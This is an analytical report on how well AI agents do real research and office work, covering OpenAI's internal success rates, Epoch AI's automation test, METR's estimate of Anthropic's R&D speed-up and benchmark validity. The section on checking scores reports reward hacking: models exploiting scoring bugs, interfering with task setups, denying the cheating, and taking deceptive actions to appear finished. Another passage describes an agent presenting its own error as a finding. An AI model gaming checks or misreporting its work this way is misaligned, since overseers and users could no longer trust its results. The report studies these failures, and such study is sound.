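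A second post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human intervention 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

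Better models may not be the only reason for the rise. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, increasing monitoring from 10% to 40% of the tasks would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 47%, even if the agents had not improved at either.

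Monitoring can also take a long time without being a difficult long-horizon task. A person who watches a training run for six hours mostly waits, and each check depends little on the one before. Work on serving code is closer to a long-horizon task, because each change has to work with the rest of a large system. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the 75% failure rate on serving code as stumbling on core software engineering.

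Leaving out uncertain outcomes could shift the measured success rate in either direction. If 30 of 100 tasks had unclear outcomes and agents succeeded at 32 of the other 70, the measured rate would be 46%, but the true rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

Human help also makes the figures harder to interpret. In September OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. Some interventions correct an agent's mistakes, but others may supply a detail the researcher forgot to mention, which a new colleague would also have needed. To compare agents with colleagues, OpenAI would have to give people a sample of the same requests and count how often they finished without help.

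Researchers use the agents heavily despite their failures. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that top users reached $23,000. Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid their human researchers $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an eight-hour day, which is half the list price of the median researcher's daily agent use. The spending doesn't show that the agents do equally good work for less money. In interviews, researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop".

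Anthropic tracks the share of its research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The measure gives more weight to tasks that take people longer, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. A task can count towards the 26% even if a person had to correct the result, so the figure is not comparable with OpenAI's success rates.

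### Work that an employer or client would accept

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether agents could take over its employees' work. The tasks were ones that staff do regularly, in five categories that include graphic design and planning research projects. The agents had to find the relevant context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch AI scored their output against a rubric of the criteria it would use to judge an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task.

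In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average. In November *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on their successors and four other models. None met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

An agent can score 65% without finishing two-thirds of the tasks. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every deliverable if an employee had submitted it. If a task had ten rubric items and an agent met each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all ten only 0.65^10 ≈ 1.3% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would have to meet each one about 93% of the time.

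In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra made an error that would have misled anyone who relied on the result. It set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a write-up might have passed this work. On a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style, while a staff designer made a clean, simple one. The agents generally did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis.

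Epoch AI's test is an imperfect comparison of agents with people. The rubric describes work that the organization would accept, but an employee's first draft might also miss some items. A fairer comparison would have graders score drafts by employees and agents without knowing which was which. The set of tasks also changes as agents improve. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that agents master, the remaining set will make agents look worse than they are at the job as a whole.

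The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. People judge whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In early results, quoted in a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, the best agent succeeded on six projects (2.5%) and GPT-5 on four (1.7%). About 46% of the failures were below a professional standard, and another 36% were incomplete or malformed.

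These scores are for models from 2025, so they don't show what agents can do in late 2026. They do show how much success depends on the kind of work. On GDPval, the test of office tasks described earlier, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% against experienced professionals. People compared the model's work with a professional's in both tests, but the success rates differ by a factor of more than 20.

### How much faster Anthropic's research has become

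METR has examined whether AI is speeding up the work of an entire laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. They reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

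METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

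| Basis of the estimate | Current pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Including unreleased models also changes the estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier figure from about 1.7 to 1.9.

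Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where they depended on redacted material. METR adds that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to take most of the case on trust, and the public evidence supports a wide range of conclusions.

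Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators there. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at a doubling of the pace, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

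The pace could have increased for reasons other than AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the increase. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, an 80% share means that AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. METR did not run a controlled experiment, so it could not observe how fast Anthropic would have improved its models without AI.

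### A faster laboratory does not require a superhuman agent

Doubling the pace of progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Cotra took no part in METR's assessment. In her account, a model's capability depends on effective compute, which is the training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If efficiency grows at rate a and compute at rate c, effective compute grows at rate a + c. To double that rate without faster growth in compute, efficiency must grow at rate

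2(a + c) − c = 2a + c,

which is 2 + c/a times as fast as before. If compute used to contribute between a third and a half of the growth, c/a is between 0.5 and 1, and efficiency must grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to between two and three times, because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to

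√(labour × experimental compute).

With no extra compute, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She calls this figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

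Even a tenfold speed-up would not show that an agent outperforms a researcher. If a researcher spends 90% of the day writing code and running experiments, and agents cut that time almost to zero, each project takes about a tenth as long and the researcher can do about ten times as much. But the agents might be useless at the remaining work, which could include deciding which experiments are worth running, and in that case they could not finish any research without the researcher.

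The same reasoning explains why a large increase in code can produce a smaller increase in research. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled the case where other work is the bottleneck. If coding took half of a researcher's time and each project needs a fixed amount of coding and of other work, reducing coding time to zero can at most double the number of projects and the amount of useful code. Kwa says others at METR disagree with his assumptions. In practice, a researcher might also write code for experiments that were not worth the effort before, which would increase the amount of code by more than the value of the results.

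Evidence about the rest of the job is mixed. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that frontier agents do poorly on open-ended research, but leaves open whether this will hold back the automation of AI development. OpenAI's interviewees said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay better at coming up with ideas. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This reflects how useful respondents think agents are to the people who remain, and doesn't imply that agents could replace everyone.

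### Are real-work horizons tens of times shorter?

OpenAI's success rates look low beside METR's time horizons, which passed 12 hours in early 2026. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this difference discredits forecasts built on benchmarks. He compares the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with horizons he projects from the capabilities index. The horizons projected for each company's own models are 33 times the internal figure at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Google's internal figure comes from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon. For the best model available on September 1, the projection is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. At these ratios, the internal 80% horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

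Twelve minutes seems hard to reconcile with agents that finish nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks, but METR's formula produces a similar number. The middles of OpenAI's two time bands, on a scale of doublings, are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Fitting a logistic curve through the success rates at those two points gives:

| Month | Success at 2–4 hours | Success at 4–8 hours | Fitted 50% horizon | Fitted 80% horizon |
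|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These horizons are rough because each curve has only two points, and the 80% figures extend far below the range of the data. But they show how much Naam's argument depends on the chosen success rate. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the forecasts predict, and in this fit it grows by only about 30% in seven months. The 50% horizon grows 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is only slightly slower than METR's estimate of 131 days for models released since 2023. If researchers delegated easier tasks in October than in March, the real growth was slower at both success rates.

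One of three objections Naam lists to his own comparison is that the capabilities index may not be the best measure to project from. The 26.7 hours is a projection, not a METR measurement. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about one hour. Even if that had doubled every 89 days, the fastest rate METR has reported for 50% horizons, it would have reached about five hours by September. Five hours is 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, compared with 133 times for the projected 26.7 hours. Much of the largest ratio therefore comes from the projection rather than from real work being hard, although a gap of 25 times would still be large.

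Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could affect the 133-fold ratio, which compares the best model from any company with OpenAI's internal results, but it does not explain the 33-fold ratio, which uses only OpenAI's models. Naam criticizes Anthropic for not releasing data as detailed as OpenAI's. Without such data, nobody outside Anthropic can test whether its agents have longer horizons on real work.

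The third objection is that some requests may be impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist, or to use data that it has no permission to read. If a fifth of all requests are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time, so its 80% horizon doesn't measure its ability. Correcting for this would raise the October success rates from 46% to 57.5% and from 35% to about 44%. The fitted 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 44. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a factor of almost three, but they couldn't explain a factor of 33 on their own.

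The two measures also count different things:

| | METR's task suite | OpenAI's internal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | METR selects them in advance | Researchers decide what to delegate |
| Instructions | Complete and clear | Whatever the researcher wrote |
| Human time | Timed or estimated for professionals new to the project | Estimated |
| Success | A program checks the result | A classifier looks for evidence of the outcome |
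| Human help | None | Possible, but the headline rates exclude tasks that needed it |

The difference in human time could be large. Suppose an OpenAI researcher who knows the code needs 30 minutes for a change that would take a contractor two hours. METR would record a two-hour task, while OpenAI might record a half-hour one, so the same success would count as four times as long for METR. If a fifth of the requests were also impossible, the two effects together would reduce the ratio of 33 to about three. The fourfold difference and the one-fifth share are only illustrations, but they show that a very large ratio can come mostly from definitions.

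How researchers choose tasks for agents could raise or lower the success rate. They may delegate the tasks they expect agents to finish, which would raise it. But they may also do the easiest tasks themselves because explaining them would take too long, or delegate a hopeless problem because they lose little if the agent fails.

Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do on messy work. Epoch AI's test, which doesn't use time horizons, supports this: even the models with the highest index scores did not produce work that Epoch AI would accept from an employee. Naam also credits METR with recognizing the problem and trying to improve its tasks, citing the November report by Kinniment and colleagues. But the factor of 33 does not measure how much harder real work is. To measure that, OpenAI could give a random sample of its researchers' requests to professionals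 of the kind METR hires, and record how long they take and how often they fail. The trial would also give a human success rate to compare with OpenAI's 46%, which is necessary to tell whether agents are better than people at this work.

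## Checks on whether the scores are earned

Most agent scores come from an automatic check, which counts a run as a success if it passes, even if the agent found a way to pass without doing the task. The check may also miss faults that would make a colleague reject the work. Several groups have therefore reviewed passing runs, and others have tested models on work that no program can score.

### How a reward can teach a shortcut

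Suppose a training task asks for a function that decides whether a number is prime, and the tests check that it answers yes for 7 and 11 and no for 8. An agent can pass and earn the full reward by writing a function that answers yes only for 7 and 11, although that function is wrong about 13. If the other three attempts in the group are honest but fail because of bugs, GRPO gives the shortcut an advantage of +1.73 and each honest attempt −0.58. A correct solution would have earned the same advantage as the shortcut, so training reinforces the shortcut just as much.

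Hiding the tests blocks this trick, but an agent that can run commands may find another, such as changing the program that does the scoring.

Shortcuts also make up more of what RL rewards as tasks get harder. Suppose an agent tries a shortcut in 2% of its attempts and the shortcut always works, while its honest attempts succeed with probability p. The share of rewarded attempts that are shortcuts is

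0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98p).

That is 4% when p is 50%, 29% when p is 5%, and 80% when p is 0.5%. A long task usually has a low p, because the honest route has many steps that can go wrong, while the shortcut may take only a few.

Reward hacking occurs in finished products. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, found explicit cases in both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Thaman (2026) lists as an open question whether RL increases reward hacking or merely coincided with other changes that do, such as greater capability. A model that reads code better will also find more loopholes in it. Separating the two explanations would require testing one model before and after RL on tasks with known loopholes, the same kind of experiment needed to measure RL's benefits.

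### Cheating on METR's long tasks

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores in METR's own evaluations by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the task's setup. METR does not think the models misunderstood the tasks, because their outputs showed awareness that users would not want this behavior, and they disavowed cheating when asked about it.

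In 2026 METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Progress Report*, 2026). It found that some of the runs that appeared to succeed on long tasks had hacked the evaluation or cheated in another way. Agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. A newsletter article, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, reports that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. This figure is second-hand, but it helps show how much cheating on that scale would matter.

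If an agent appears to succeed in a share a of its runs, and a share c of those successes are invalid, its valid success rate is

a(1 − c).

If an agent succeeds in 50% of runs and 16% of those successes come from cheating, its valid success rate is 42%. That may understate its ability, because the agent might have completed some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Excluding the cheating runs, which are 8% of the total, gives 42/92, or about 46%.

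A difference of eight percentage points in the success rate can change a time horizon substantially, because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. If 16% of successes are invalid at every task length, the valid success rate is 50% where the apparent rate is 59.5%. METR's first fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6 gave a horizon of 14.5 hours. On that curve, the apparent rate is 59.5% at about seven hours, so counting only valid successes would cut the horizon roughly in half.

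METR's published horizons don't need a correction that large, because METR already looks for hacks, and only the ones it misses inflate the horizon. It searches the runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs and settle the final scores. Scores that developers publish straight from the test program haven't had this review, so any hack in the runs can inflate them.

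Counting a task as solved if the agent passes it at least once is even riskier. An agent that passes a task by cheating in 8% of runs has a 39% chance (1 − 0.92⁶) of passing at least once in six runs, even if it cannot do the task.

### Code that passes the tests but fails review

An honest solution can also pass the tests without being good enough to use. In 2025 METR's staff reviewed the code one model had written for 18 tasks, judging each solution as a whole, and the model did substantially worse than under automatic scoring. The tasks were large, with human solutions changing more than 500 lines of code on average.

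METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale with outside reviewers in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The study used 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, all from three open-source projects. Four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

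Maintainers are not perfectly consistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of those, and METR compares the models' results with that rate.

The five models passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%. The maintainers accepted about 21% of attempts, on average 34.9 points below the pass rate. They rejected roughly 63% of the model patches that had passed the tests, compared with 32% of the human patches. METR then divided the acceptance rates by 68%, the rate for human patches, to allow for the maintainers' strictness. This reduced the gap between the test scores and the acceptance rates to 24.2 points.

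The 68% is based on only 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's intervals don't include. The adjusted gap would still be substantial at either end of that range, at about 18 points if the true figure were 55% and about 30 if it were 81%.

Some patches failed review because they had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others did not fix the reported problem, or broke something else. The acceptance rate barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality, which is progress the acceptance rate does not measure.

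METR does not conclude that agents are unable to write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the style problems. On the other hand, the maintainers were told to overlook missing tests, which they would normally require, and this favoured the agents. It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counts only models that were the best available at their release.

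The human patches in this study changed about 17 lines on average, so most of the tasks are too small to count as long-horizon. METR's first comparison used much larger tasks, but it covered only 18 of them and tested only one model. Reviewers probably object to more in a large change than in a small one, though neither study tested this directly.

### Strict tests and public answers

Tests can also reject good work. The tests in a coding benchmark often come from the change that a project adopted, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that such tests can be too strict because they were written to check one particular solution. In METR's maintainer study, the maintainers looked at failing patches for 27 tasks and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of the tasks. On desktop tasks, Dong and colleagues found that 14% of the failures they re-examined were really successes.

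To correct for both kinds of error, let v be the share of passes that are invalid and w the share of failures that are really successes. The true success rate is then

a(1 − v) + (1 − a)w.

If 16% of passes are invalid (v) and 14% of failures should have been passes (w), an agent that scores 40% has a true success rate of 42%, because the two errors nearly cancel. An agent that scores 90% would have a true rate of 77%, because it has few failures to reclassify. Invalid passes therefore matter most for high scores, which people are most likely to call superhuman. The values of v and w come from different benchmarks and serve only as an illustration.

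An agent may also pass because it has already seen the answer. Benchmarks built from open-source projects are especially exposed to this, since the original fix is public and may be in a model's training data. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports OpenAI's February 2026 argument that such contamination, together with faults in the tests, had made SWE-bench Verified a poor measure of frontier progress. This is a reason to distrust small differences near the top of the benchmark, but it does not establish how many points leaked answers add to a score.

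METR's own comparison comes closer to measuring the effect of leaked answers. Removing the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, but the model could just be particularly good at the five RE-Bench problems. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to write new problems of the same type after the model's training ended and compare its scores on the old and new ones.

A developer can raise a model's score without having the answers. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a company could do this by training on many machine-learning and cybersecurity problems, the kinds that METR uses. According to the article, only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one extra success would raise the success rate there by seven percentage points. A model trained this way would be better at such problems, but its horizon would be weaker evidence of how well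 it does other work of the same length.

### Work that no program can score

Agents are strongest on tasks where progress is easy to verify. According to METR, they complete software projects of this kind that would take human experts days or weeks. In the MirrorCode benchmark, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the source code, but it can compare its version with the original as it works. Agents did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment or an understanding of what an adversary would do.

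The same contrast appears within a single model. In a June evaluation, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Later models have improved on the first kind of work. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its performance on a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun.

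Choices like these can decide whether a long project succeeds. Suppose a project depends on three decisions about what to measure, and an agent makes each one correctly 60% of the time. Even if it does everything else perfectly, only about 22% of its projects (0.6³) will succeed. An automatic check would not catch the failures, because it would measure the wrong thing too.

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that test judgment to METR's time-horizon work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In the first, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the second, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a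 dataset of rated conceptual arguments in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

The article doesn't give the number of designs the staff scored, so a result of "none" is hard to interpret. No useful designs in 10 attempts would be consistent with a true rate as high as 26%. With none in 100, the upper limit would be about 3%.

The article also reports that models have improved at evaluation design. METR rates recent models, including Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". This seems hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful. One possible explanation is that a design can meet the scoring standard without being one METR's researchers would want to run. If so, the designs could steadily improve while the number of useful ones stayed at zero.

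### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures a narrower kind of judgment. It shows a model two proposals for AI safety research and asks which proposal experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers rated the proposals for each research question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their ratings.

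Researchers' preferences matched 53% of the time before discussion, and 68% of the time among preferences they held with strong confidence after discussion. The final set of 92 pairs includes only strong preferences with ratings at least two points apart, and Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement on these pairs at 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general agent benchmarks.

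With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. It is also the highest of several scores, and if ten models guessed at random, the best would score about 58% on average.

The benchmark treats the researchers' preferences as correct, so a model that judged research better than they did would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each researcher picks the better proposal with probability q, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

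q² + (1 − q)²,

and setting this to 0.77 gives q ≈ 0.87. A judge who was always right would match a researcher's preference 87% of the time, well above Fable 5's 60%. Superior judgment therefore can't explain the low scores unless the researchers share the same mistaken preferences.

The way the models read the proposals may be a better explanation. In some pairs, both proposals answer the same research question, and in others they answer different questions. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs with different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, fewer than expected by chance. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, on pairs about the same question, models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers it, which doesn't guarantee good research.

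A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 seemed to use few tokens and had no web search. The 77% therefore measures quick human judgment. Researchers with a day to read the related work might agree with one another more often, and a model allowed to use more tokens might also do better.

Baig and colleagues nevertheless think future models could close the gap with people, citing Fable 5's 69% on pairs from different questions.

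### Does judgment lag behind, or is it hard to see?

One explanation for these results is that RL mainly improves work that a program can check. A coding agent can practise on millions of attempts and have each one scored immediately, which isn't possible for research proposals. Epoch AI likewise warns that the acceleration it found in mathematics and programming may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

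The other explanation is that judgment is improving too, but later, and that current tests are too small or too crude to show it. The two make different predictions:

| Future observation | If RL mainly improves checkable work | If judgment improves later |
|---|---|---|
| Models get much better at coding and mathematics | Judgment scores hardly change | Judgment scores rise after a delay |
| Researchers build a far larger version of TASTE | Newer models still score near chance | Newer models score higher than older ones |
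| A developer finds a way to score one kind of judgment automatically | Rapid gains, on that kind only | Gains that also appear in other kinds |

The TASTE results fit the first explanation better. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance at choosing proposals despite their strength on agent benchmarks. But TASTE can detect only large differences between models. Researchers would need about 1,500 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65%. With 92 pairs, they could expect to detect a rise of about 20 points. A newer model could judge proposals a good deal better than Fable 5 without a detectable difference in its TASTE score.

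The models' evaluation design went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it, which favours the second explanation and suggests that at least one kind of judgment has improved within a year. This does not show that RL on checkable tasks caused the improvement, since the newer models also had better pretraining.

On present evidence, agents are clearly further ahead on checkable work than on judgment, though their judgment is probably improving at least somewhat. A more direct test would be to train a copy of a pretrained model with RL on checkable tasks only, then compare it with the original on a judgment benchmark of a few thousand pairs. If the trained copy did no better, that would strongly support the first explanation. Even then, the result might not settle the question for real research, where it can take years to learn whether a direction was worth choosing. METR's Matt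 Putz, who contributed to the November report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.
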